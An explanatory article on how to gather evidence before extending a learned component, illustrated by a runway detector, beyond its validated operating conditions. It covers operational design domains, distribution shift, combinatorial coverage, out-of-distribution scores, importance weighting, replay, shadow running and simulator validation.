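# Evidence for Letting a Learned Component Operate Beyond Its Validated Conditions

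## What is an operating envelope, and why does evidence for a learned component stop at its edge?

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which a system may operate. One form is the flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and airspeed at which an aircraft must be able to fly. In an engineered system, a learned component is a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it as rules. Examples include a neural network that finds a runway in a camera image and one that detects pedestrians for a driverless car.

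Before a learned component enters service, its developer gathers evidence that it performs acceptably. This evidence always comes from particular conditions, such as certain roads, certain hospitals or a certain season. The part of the envelope that the evidence covers is called the validated conditions. Operators eventually ask for an extension, which is permission to use the component in conditions that the evidence does not cover, or with less supervision than the developer assumed when gathering it. Aviation, road transport, medicine and nuclear power have all expanded their use of automation in stages, but they developed much of their practice for hardware and hand-written software, and it does not easily apply to learned components.

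### A fair-weather runway detector

Suppose an airliner has a camera in its nose and a neural network that draws a box around the runway in each image. The manufacturer has validated the network in daylight and dry weather. The airline now wants to use it at dusk and in rain.

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written description of the conditions for which engineers designed an automated system, such as road type or airspace, weather, speed and time of day. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defines an ODD for this task with four requirements. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, the aircraft must be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, and the landing must take place in clear daylight without fog or rain. The cone's limits include a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical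 miles along the approach and a roll angle of at most 10 degrees either way.

The edge of an ODD sometimes marks where the data ran out rather than where danger begins. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of about 110,000 synthetic runway images, extended an earlier ODD from single-runway airports to airports with several runways. The researchers kept the restriction to good weather so that they could compare their image sources, some of which cannot render night or storms. The choice did not depend on whether rain makes runways harder to detect.

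The written edge can also be in the wrong place. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, describe an ODD as a list of parameters, the permitted range of each and, where it matters, how often the values occur. In their hypothetical takeoff example, the specification stops at Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed on takeoff, so the actual envelope is wider than the specified one. A missing parameter is harder to notice. If the specification lists altitude and airspeed but omits air temperature, data from an unusually warm day can satisfy every written limit and still cause the model to respond incorrectly. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring in service may not catch such data, since engineers who knew to monitor the missing parameter would have included it in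 the specification.

Rain at the runway is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the mix of situations in the training or test data and the mix in use. Dario and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, where the input looks different but its content is the same (a wet runway is still a runway), from semantic shift, where the content is new, such as a type of object absent from the training data.

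An extension also affects the safety case, which is the structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, point out that such an argument holds only while its stated context holds. Suppose the manufacturer claims in its safety case that the detector is safe for advising pilots on approaches in clear daylight. If someone changes "clear daylight" to "dusk and rain", the test reports remain true, but they support only the original claim.

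### Why test results do not carry over

A radio altimeter finds an aircraft's height by timing a radio echo from the ground and multiplying half the round-trip time by the speed of light. An engineer can examine that formula and the circuitry behind it to work out whether rain slows the signal or returns a false echo, and can put a bound on the effect. The engineer can't analyze the runway detector this way, because it consists of a very large set of fitted numbers, none of which stands for rain.

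*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies expert committee report, centres on this difference. A learned component is specified by a set of training examples instead of the written functional specification a conventional component has. That set is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should produce a response between their labels. Dusk might lie between day and night in some useful sense, but an image with water streaking across the lens does not lie between any two dry images.

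That leaves testing. A test's overall score is an average over the inputs used. Suppose the manufacturer tests its detector on 100,000 images from supposedly dry daytime approaches, but 1% of them show rain. (Images outside the intended conditions are common enough. When Dario and colleagues checked the aircraft positions and attitudes in 12,212 synthetic training images against their ODD, only about 64% of the images fell inside it.) The detector gets 99.9% of the images right. The invented figures below are consistent with that score.

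| Condition | Images | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 99,000 | 50 | 99.95% |
| Rain | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| All | 100,000 | 100 | 99.9% |

Half of all the errors come from the 1% of images with rain in them. The overall error rate is the error rate in rain times the share of rainy images, plus the error rate in dry conditions times the share of dry images. On a route where 30% of approaches are wet, the same detector's error rate is 0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 0.05%, or about 1.5%. That is about fifteen times the rate in the test report, even though the detector has not changed and the report contained no mistake.

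This pattern is likely, not just possible. According to the National Academies, statistical learning tends to achieve a low overall error rate by trading worse performance on rare cases for better performance on common ones, so errors rise when the rare cases become common. They give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed where the patients are mostly veterans or rural residents.

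Reporting accuracy separately for each condition helps a good deal, but someone must first think to treat rain as a separate condition, and the test set must contain enough rain images to give a reliable estimate. Even then, the results don't show how accurate the component is at dusk, because the test set contained no dusk images.

Measurements on real runways show how large the drop can be. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) trained a standard detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports, then tested it on 200 daytime and 200 night-time images from eight other airports. They measured average precision, which here combines results at ten thresholds for how closely the predicted box must overlap the true one. A perfect score is 100. The detector scored 58.60 by day and 15.21 at night. Adding simulated night images to the training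 data raised the night scores to between 42 and 44, still well below the same models' daytime scores. A production system would have far more training data, so these results can't be used to estimate the size of the drop for the airliner. The airline also couldn't estimate a score for dusk by interpolating between the day and night scores.

A learned component may still work outside its validated conditions. Dario and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct. That set need not match the training distribution, because a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on some familiar ones. But no one can map the scope, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible input. The airline's detector may work well in rain, but no one can tell from the existing tests.

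Even inside the envelope, learned components are far from meeting established safety practice. Describing the field at the end of 2024, the National Academies compared 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with an error rate of one in a billion, which they call a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough, since the first figure is for single photographs and the second is for whole systems with backups, and the committee proposes surrounding the learned component with other sensors and fault detection. Its underlying concern is that the statistics behind current components give little weight to rare events, so nobody can promise that a component will do equally well everywhere it has to work. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, told Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, that machine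 learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy while safety engineers worry about the worst case. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, added that safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a given level of safety, whereas machine learning aims for a model that generalises everywhere. These two approaches conflict directly when a component's envelope is extended.

### Four kinds of extension

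Adding new conditions, such as dusk and rain, is the most visible kind of extension. The old tests included none of these situations, or too few to noticeably affect the average. How much this matters depends on how far the new conditions are from the old ones, and measuring that distance is a separate problem.

Reducing human supervision can raise a system's error rate even when the images and the detector's accuracy stay the same. Suppose the detector draws a wrong box on one approach in 1,000, and a pilot watching a display notices 99 of every 100 wrong boxes. The airline then records one uncorrected error per 100,000 approaches. If it connects the detector directly to the autopilot and removes the pilot's check, the rate rises to one in 1,000. The earlier record covered the detector and pilot working together, so it doesn't apply to the detector alone. This is why Paterson and colleagues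 insist that safety claims make sense only in relation to a component's role in a system, the system's surroundings and the hazards there.

Greater exposure, meaning more aircraft or more hours, creates a different problem. The estimate of the error rate is as good as it was, but it may no longer be good enough. At one dangerous error per million landings, a trial fleet making 10,000 landings a year would average one such error per century, while a fleet making five million would average five a year. After a first year without such an error, the trial fleet's operators could hardly tell that rate from one ten times higher. A bigger fleet also visits more places. The National Academies describe roads, hospitals and similar settings as open worlds, where a system will encounter new kinds of object even while it stays inside its operational domain. More hours of operation bring more of these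 new objects.

The last kind is a changed model in unchanged conditions. Retraining changes the parameters throughout a network, and so changes which inputs it gets wrong. Different models have different scopes, as Dario and colleagues note, so a test of the old version is at best indirect evidence about the new one. In the runway experiment, Chigot and colleagues kept the number of synthetic training images at 10,000 but made half of them night scenes. The daytime score of the detector trained only on synthetic images fell from 59.04 to 57.55, while that of a detector trained on both real and synthetic images rose from 65.25 to 66.77. These differences are small and could be partly chance. Still, a team that retrained a detector only to improve its performance at night would need to test it again in daytime.

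In practice, these kinds of change occur together. Developers usually prepare a detector for rain by training it on rain, which changes the model. If they then deploy the new version at more airports, exposure grows as well. Dietterich recommends responding to novelty by collecting more data, then retraining and revalidating. Revalidating takes the most work because the dry-weather evidence is for the previous model.

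### Ariane 5 flight 501

The error of applying evidence beyond the conditions it covers is older than machine learning. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The system's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as that of the one then used on Ariane 4.

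One function in that software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that, after a late hold, the crew could restart the countdown without realigning the sensors, which took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it for what the board called "commonality reasons", presumably because it seemed unwise to change software that worked.

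While it ran, the function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can hold nothing larger than 32,767. Ariane 4's trajectory kept the value safely below that limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the conversion overflowed. The processor then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had stopped for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated a diagnostic pattern from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

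The project had evidence from Ariane 4's flights, and the supplier had rigorously tested the unit against environmental conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5. But the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so no test used it. In 1992 they also decided to replace the real units with software models in the full-flight simulations, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The board accepted the technical arguments for that decision but found "a definite risk" in treating previous use on Ariane 4 as validation. A ground test with simulated signals from the new trajectory would have exposed the fault.

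Engineers had already identified seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected four and left three unprotected because they reasoned that physics or a wide margin would keep those values small. For the horizontal variable, that reasoning held on Ariane 4, but the unit's specification did not state the limit. The board thought such a statement should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. It recommended that the project include trajectory data in specifications and tests, identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives, and verify the range of each variable.

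A reviewer can carry out those instructions for each conversion in Ariane's code, but the runway detector has no equivalent list of seven variables. Its validity depends on the training images having varied in every way that will matter in service, and the National Academies conclude that engineers cannot check this before deployment.

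## How far are the new conditions from the validated ones?

Before any testing starts, engineers can list how a landing at dusk in rain differs from one in dry daylight, even though they can't list every property of an image that matters to a runway detector. They write down the parameters that describe the conditions, with their ranges and dependencies, and compare both which situations are possible and how often they occur. Then they repeat the hazard analysis for whatever is new.

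### Parameters, ranges and dependencies

Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters, such as rain, air temperature and brightness, describe conditions outside the aircraft. Operational parameters, such as altitude and pitch, describe the aircraft itself. System health parameters cover which failures and how much wear the system must tolerate. Rain is environmental, but it also puts water on the camera lens, so the airline must decide whether the detector has to cope with a partly obscured view.

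Ranges treat each parameter separately, but many parameters depend on each other. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) expresses a road-vehicle ODD in a configuration language so that software can reject invalid entries. One rule is that if the ODD includes trucks, lanes must be wider than 2.6 metres. Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* uses similar rules to rule out situations that make no sense, such as a car crossing a highway, and then matches recorded data to the remaining scenarios. A developer can then check whether each scenario has any data, whether it has enough, and whether the overall mix is unbiased. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, the ranges shrink at each step from the aircraft to the model. The learned take-off function covers only part of the flight envelope, from Mach 0 to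 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The model inside that function has a lower limit of 0 feet because there is too little take-off data from below sea level. They then sort the data that a model may meet into six categories, shown here relative to the model's own limits.

| Category | Meaning | Take-off example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
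| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Inside only because of a data error | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, entered as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside every written limit, but only because a parameter is missing | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, with air temperature unlisted |

Some corner cases are impossible. Mach 0 at 15,000 feet would require a runway at an altitude where none exists.

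A point's category depends on where the boundary lies. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but an ordinary point for the surrounding function, whose range continues down to −1,300 feet. If the developer collected enough data from low-lying airports to lower the model's limit, the old sea-level tests would no longer test the boundary. Engineers who extend the model's range therefore have to reclassify the old data as well as classify the new.

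### What pairwise coverage checks

Suppose the airline has ten parameters and divides each into four levels, such as dry, light rain, moderate rain and heavy rain. That gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Some are impossible, but excluding them usually still leaves more than a team could test.

Pairwise coverage requires only that every level of each parameter appear at least once with every level of every other parameter. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, so there are 720 combinations to cover. One test covers 45 of them, and about 30 well-chosen tests can cover them all. The table shows how the work grows for larger groups of parameters.

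| Parameters taken together | Groups | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests possible in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 720 | 16 |
| 3 | 120 | 7,680 | 64 |
| 4 | 210 | 53,760 | 256 |
| 6 | 210 | 860,160 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that occur only when three conditions are combined. For example, the detector might work at dusk, in rain, under bright runway lights, and under any two of these conditions, but draw its box around a reflection when all three coincide. Any three parameters have 64 combinations of levels, and a suite of 30 tests can include at most 30 of them.

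The case for testing small groups of parameters together comes from conventional software. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn describes a device from 15 years of medical device recalls that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) reported that a single value caused roughly 40% of the failures in a web server and two parameters together caused another 30%. Pairwise tests would find the remaining failures, nearly a third, only by luck. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, several studies found that covering all four-way to six-way combinations exposed every fault that exhaustive testing did.

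This probably does not carry over to a neural network. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial testing assumes most failures involve few factors, and that earlier uses of it on deep learning aimed for varied inputs without modelling how the factors jointly affect the network. A more basic problem is that "dusk and light rain" describes an enormous number of different images, and a correct answer on one of them is little evidence about the rest. In the medical device, by contrast, one test with the altitude at 0 and the flow at 2.1 is enough to establish what the code does with those values.

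The guarantee also depends on how engineers divide the conditions into parameters, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) notes for systems that answer questions about images. If the airline merges light and weather into one parameter with 16 levels, pairwise tests must include every combination of light and weather with every level of each remaining parameter, which they need not do if light and weather stay separate.

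Coverage can also measure distance. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a set difference measure, the share of combinations in the new data that never occur in the old. Suppose the old service allowed only daylight and dry weather, the new one adds dusk and light rain, and the other eight parameters keep all four levels. If the old data contained every permitted combination, then 67 of the 580 pairs in the new service, or about 12%, are new. Of the full ten-way combinations, 75% are new. Both figures describe the same extension, so reporting only the 12% would be accurate but would make the extension look small. A larger figure does not always mean more errors. Cody (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, reports that such measures can correlate with classification error,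 but their usefulness depends heavily on the dataset.

### How often situations occur

Coverage counts a wet approach once, whether it happens daily or once a decade. To compare frequencies, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, use the total variation distance. For each category of situation, they take the difference between its share of the test suite and its share of real operation, ignoring the sign. They add these differences and halve the sum. The result runs from 0, for identical mixes, to 1, for mixes with nothing in common, and it equals the largest disagreement about the probability of any group of categories. (They also report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each mix with the average of the two.)

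In the earlier runway example, the share of rain rose from 1% in the tests to 30% on the new route, so the distance is ½ × (0.29 + 0.29), or 0.29. Multiplying this by the 4.95-point gap between the detector's error rates in wet and dry conditions gives the rise in the overall error rate, about 1.4 percentage points. If the error rate in rain is unknown, the distance implies only that the overall rate can't rise by more than 29 points. *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation (2021)* argues that distance plays a fundamental part in the upper bound on error in a new environment. That seems right, but a 29-point bound is too loose to be of much use for a safety-critical component.

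The airline also doesn't know the real mix on a route it has hardly flown. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine a prior guess with observed counts in a Bayesian estimate. The strength of the guess is the number of imaginary observations it counts for, and they use a range of strengths because nobody can justify one exact value. Suppose weather records suggest that 10% of approaches are wet, the airline gives this guess a strength of 5 to 20, and 12 of its first 40 approaches are wet. The estimated wet share is then (0.5 + 12)/45, or 28%, at a strength of 5 and (2 + 12)/60, or 23%, at a strength of 20. The distance from the old test set is therefore between 0.22 and 0.27. This interval reflects only doubt about the strength of the guess. With 40 approaches, chance alone could easily shift the observed wet share by 7 points either way.

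The numerical example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues is less informative than it looks. It has 32 categories, formed from two levels each of weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed, and a synthetic suite of 1,600 scenarios that deliberately overrepresents difficult conditions. They report a distance between 0.001 and 0.005 and conclude that the suite is highly representative. But in their published probabilities, bad weather makes up 30% of the assumed operating conditions and, after the extra weighting, about 38% of the suite, so the distance between those two mixes must be at least 0.08. They probably also used the suite's own 1,600 counts as the observations of real operation, since the reported distances grow with the strength of the prior almost exactly as they would in that case. If so, the close match results largely from comparing the suite with itself. They acknowledge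 that the suite and the estimate of real operation often come from the same limited data, but leave this dependence to future work. An airline could avoid the problem by estimating the mix from flight and weather records that weren't used to build its tests.

A good test suite need not match real frequencies. Engineers have reason to include a larger share of rain than they expect on the route, because rare conditions otherwise yield too few results. They then need an independent estimate of how often each condition will occur, so that they can weight its results.

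### Repeating the hazard analysis

A new condition can create a hazard without changing the detector's accuracy. An aircraft needs more distance to stop on a wet runway, so an error that puts the touchdown point 200 metres too far along may be harmless on a dry runway but dangerous on a wet one. Skoglund and colleagues explain that the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 ties the analysis of hazards from faults to the intended context, while ISO 21448, also for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise because a working system is not good enough for its surroundings. ISO 21448 therefore covers a detector that works as built but misreads a reflection.

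For each category of data, Kaakai and colleagues ask what the model might do, what requirement follows, what the development process must check and what the surrounding system can do about it. For edge and corner cases, the model might malfunction, and the system could watch for extreme values and switch to a backup. For conditions that the surrounding function must handle but the model was not built for, such as take-offs below sea level, the requirement is that the model never receive the data. For novelty data, most of the protection comes before release, from a thorough search for missing parameters, though a check on the output may catch a response that is plainly out of range.

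For the airline, this means reviewing every row that dusk and rain have added or moved. The old hazard analysis still holds for dry daylight, provided the model and its role have not changed.

### A boundary drawn from recorded data

So far a person has chosen every limit. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the boundary from recorded operation instead. Each record becomes an anchor point, for example one combination of altitude, speed and closing rate. Any new condition x gets an affinity to each anchor, equal to 1 at the anchor itself and falling towards 0 with distance:

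α₁(x) = exp(−½ × [(difference in parameter 1)² / s₁² + (difference in parameter 2)² / s₂² + …])

The widths s₁, s₂ and so on depend on how close the nearest other anchor is, so an isolated record extends the boundary less than one in a crowded region. The method then combines the affinities to all N anchors:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If a condition has affinities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to three anchors, the combined value is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.73. The condition counts as inside the ODD if this value reaches a threshold. Developers use held-out records to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of similar future records. They can also supply known bad conditions, and the method narrows the nearby anchors until the value for each bad condition falls below a stated limit.

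Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial domains whose true shape they knew. The natural comparison is a convex hull, the tightest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data. For a domain made of two separate discs, the method's region had an overlap of 0.855 with the true one, where 1 is perfect. The hull's overlap was only 0.488 because it also fills the space between the discs. For a ring, the two methods scored about the same. On the two-dimensional domains, standard density estimators ranked points as well as or slightly better than the new method, and Christensen and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They value the method because the same data always produce the same boundary, regardless of the order of the records. With a fixed threshold on a sparse five-dimensional domain, the method wrongly accepted 86% of the points that lay outside.

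They then applied it to two experimental aircraft collision-avoidance systems with known domains, using 622,110 records for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. With the threshold set to exclude at most 10% of similar records, more than 99% of the test points the method accepted were inside the known domain. But it accepted only 59% of the points inside the vertical system's domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's, because the 10% limit applies to conditions like those on record, and the records did not cover large parts of either domain. In another test, they removed a region in which two aircraft are close in altitude seconds before their nearest approach. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of points there, and the new method accepted 4.2%. The new method's rate fell to 0.55% once the developers supplied points from the region as examples of bad conditions.

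An airline could use such a map to see which proposed conditions lie far from any recorded flight, but not to show that the nearby ones are safe. Christensen and colleagues say that the boundary encloses regions where data are dense, so an unsafe condition that crews have flown often would fall inside it. They also drew their test points from the same sources as their anchors, and did not examine what happens when operation drifts away from the data used in development.

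### What a human description leaves out

In their 2024 position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid object to the starting point of all these methods, the ODD. An ODD lists what people notice, such as road layout, signs and weather, while a neural network receives arrays of numbers and may respond to patterns people have no name for. They show a photograph of street art that a widely used object detector labelled as a bus. No sensible list of road conditions would have included that painting. Engineers also should not assume that fog and rain are as hard for the model as they are for people. In their view, writing the ODD more precisely would close a few more gaps at best, and it could give false confidence.

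Some researchers propose examining the model itself to find out where it works, then translating the result into terms safety engineers can use. They say they are unsure whether this is feasible.

The objection seems right that a parameter list cannot show that the detector works everywhere the permission allows, but the list is still needed to state the permission. A crew can check whether it is raining, and a regulator can write "no rain" into an approval, but neither can do this with a pattern of pixels that has no name.

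### Distance inside the model

One reply to Ryan and McDermid is to measure distance in terms the model has learned. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it produces an output. Engineers can compute how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images, or how uncertain the network's output is, and use either as an out-of-distribution score. A runtime monitor can compute the score in flight, and engineers can also compute it before approval by running a batch of rain images through the detector. No one has to label the images or identify how they differ from the training images.

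Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that feature distance measures how unusual an image is in respects the network learned to distinguish, and that uncertainty measures how unsure the network is between the labels it knows. Neither measures whether the image comes from new conditions. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a common feature-distance score to separate images of dogs from the familiar ones. The score's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random dog image as more unusual than a random familiar one, was 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two largely overlapped.

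Larger networks had the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and new images, an advantage no real detector has, but it still could not separate the two cleanly on the harder datasets. Keeping only the most useful features raised the distance score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the features that helped with one set of new images made the score worse on others. An airline that tuned its score on rain therefore could not assume that the score would work at dusk.

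A score that reliably detects a change may not show what kind of change it is. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection (2025)* compared several detectors on networks trained with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, but their scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily. Photographs altered by a method designed to make a network fail scored closer to normal than pictures of butterflies did. This ordering is wrong for safety, because a small change that causes errors matters more than a large one the system would never meet.

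Distance does carry some information. In an unrelated field, *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations (2026)* found that detectors tended to do worse on more distant groups (a rank correlation of −0.58 over 18 pairs), but they missed the group nearest to the training data most. *Round-Trip Consistency (2026)* reports a more encouraging result for a model that simulates a physical flow both forwards and backwards in time. The mismatch after a round trip predicted the model's true error on held-out data. On a kind of flow the model had never seen, the mismatch in the early steps was larger than any value from familiar flows, though the separation weakened later. The researchers tested only one unfamiliar flow, and a runway detector has no equivalent of running time backwards.

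The evidence supports acting only on high scores. If rain images score as highly unusual, the airline should investigate before going further, and it can use the scores to choose which images to label first. A low score should not shorten the testing, because the dog images scored low too. Retraining the detector on rain also changes its features, so distances measured with the old network do not apply to the new one, whereas a rainfall limit in millimetres per hour means the same thing after retraining.

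## What can tests show before the system is used in the new conditions?

The airline has to estimate the detector's error rate in rain and at dusk, because measuring how much these conditions differ from dry daylight does not give that rate. It can collect new images, reweight its old results, replay recordings, run the detector without giving it control, stage tests at a closed site or simulate approaches. Each method leaves out some part of a real landing, so a safety case usually needs several.

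### New data from the target conditions

The most direct evidence comes from cameras on aircraft that pilots already fly through dusk and rain. People mark the runway's true position in each image, and engineers count how often the detector gets it wrong. If the images are a fair sample of wet approaches, this count provides an estimate of the detector's error rate on them.

A fair sample is hard to get. Pilots divert around the worst storms, so recordings contain too little heavy rain. Frames from one approach also share the same runway, sky and water on the lens, so 10,000 frames from 20 approaches carry far less information than one frame from each of 10,000 approaches. Engineers should therefore base the stated uncertainty of their result on the number of approaches rather than the number of frames.

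The new data also need checking. Engineers can compare the hand-drawn boxes with positions computed from satellite navigation and a runway survey, and the weather labels with airport records. Paterson and colleagues also insist that whoever collects the final test data work independently of the model's developers, because a developer who has seen those data can tune the model to them. They want the final test data to contain a larger share of difficult but realistic cases than normal service would, so the model's raw score on them does not estimate its error rate in service.

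### Reweighting the old results

Importance weighting estimates performance in new conditions from labelled data collected in old ones. It gives extra weight to old test images of a kind that will be more common in the new service:

new error rate = average over old test images of (weight × error)

weight = probability of such an image in the new conditions ÷ its probability in the old ones

The error is 1 if the detector got the image wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose the airline has 10,000 labelled images and knows how much light rain to expect on a new route.

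| Condition | Old share | New share | Weight | Errors | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 9 | 6 |
| Light rain | 10% | 40% | 4 | 20 | 80 |

The unweighted error rate is 29 in 10,000, or 0.29%, and the weighted rate is 86 in 10,000, or 0.86%. With two categories, weighting gives the same result as averaging their error rates in proportion to their new shares, but it also works when rainfall and light vary continuously. Weighting assumes that light rain on the new route looks like light rain in the old tests and that the right answer for any given image has not changed. Because a few images now count for so much, the weighted estimate is only about as precise as one from 5,000 equally weighted images.

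Now suppose 5% of approaches on the route have heavy rain, which the old tests never included. The weight for heavy rain would be 0.05 divided by zero. Leaving those approaches out does not help, because the detector could be right or wrong on all of them, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 5.8%. If the old set had one heavy-rain image, the formula could be computed, with a weight of 500 for that image. The estimate would then be about 0.8% if the detector got the image right and about 5.8% if it got it wrong.

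A bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 shows what unlabelled images from the new conditions can and cannot add. It applies to models that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patch of an image belongs to a runway:

new error ≤ old error + D + λ

D is the largest change, from the old conditions to the new ones, in how often any two models of the chosen type disagree. Engineers can estimate it without labels because it depends only on whether models agree, not on which one is right. λ is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single model of that type could achieve, so estimating it requires labels from the new conditions.

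In dry daylight, a long bright strip is nearly always the runway, but in rain it may be a reflection on a wet taxiway. If no model of the chosen type can distinguish the runway from the reflection, none can do well in both conditions, and λ is large. The unlabelled images would look the same whether λ was 0.5% or 30%. With an old error of 0.1% and a D of 20%, the bound would be 20.6% for the smaller λ and 50.1% for the larger.

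For a large network the bound is usually looser than this. Such a network can easily distinguish rainy images from dry ones, so two networks could agree on every dry image and disagree on every rainy one, which puts D near 100%. The bound then permits any error rate. In practice, someone therefore has to label images from the new conditions.

### Replay and shadow running

In replay, engineers feed recorded sensor data to a new version of the software. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe replay as common practice for driver-assistance and automated driving systems. It lets a company test each software change without driving the whole distance again, provided the company has validated the replay process and changed only the software. If the company changes a sensor's resolution or mounting position,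 the old recordings no longer match what the sensor would record, and the company must repeat the full road test.

The airline can replay recordings made in rain to test whether a retrained detector finds the runway more often than its predecessor did on the same approaches. Replaying dry-weather recordings, even repeatedly, provides no evidence about performance in rain. Engineers can check the replay process by running each recording through the software version that was in use when it was made. If the outputs differ from those logged in flight, the replay has probably changed the timing or the image format.

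Recorded data don't change in response to the detector's output. If the detector placed the runway five metres too far left in every frame, replay would show a steady five-metre error because the pilot had kept the aircraft on course. An autopilot following the detector would have moved the aircraft and changed the next image, and the error might then have shrunk or grown.

Shadow running has the same gap. The detector runs on live images in flight while the pilot does all the flying, and the system only logs the detector's outputs. Unlike replay, this tests the onboard computer and sensors in whatever weather occurs. It also suits an extension that removes human checking, because the log includes the wrong boxes that a pilot would have caught.

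Engineers need an independent reference, such as satellite positions and a runway survey, to decide which logged outputs were wrong. Comparing outputs with the pilot's judgment is less reliable because the pilot may be mistaken, and both may be wrong even when they agree. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss those shared errors, so engineers should also label a random sample of the agreements to estimate how many there are.

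### Tests at a closed site

On a closed track, the system controls a real vehicle, so the test includes the feedback that replay and shadow running leave out. Engineers can wet the surface, move a dummy pedestrian into the vehicle's path and measure whether it stops in time. An airline's nearest equivalent is a test flight to a quiet airport with a pilot ready to take over. These tests support claims about particular manoeuvres, for instance that the system can stop from 50 km/h on a surface with a stated level of grip.

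Track tests can't show how often the system will fail in service, because engineers choose the cases and so leave out situations they didn't expect. A vehicle that stops for the same dummy a hundred times will probably stop for it again at that crossing, but this is weak evidence that it will stop for pedestrians in general. Sprinklers may also produce larger drops than natural rain, and they don't reduce daylight as rain clouds do. Engineers can check a track test by measuring rainfall, grip and light during each run, repeating the run, and comparing some results with the same manoeuvre in natural rain.

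### Checking a simulator against reality

A simulator can produce thousands of dangerous approaches without risk and vary one condition at a time. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) describe two ways it can mislead. If the simulated world is easier than the real one, failures never appear and testers gain false confidence. If the simulation contains errors of its own, testers spend time on faults the real system doesn't have. Of the 235 studies they reviewed, 132 compared simulation directly with reality, but only 61 measured more than one of the following: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even a study that measured several might not show which difference changed a test's result.

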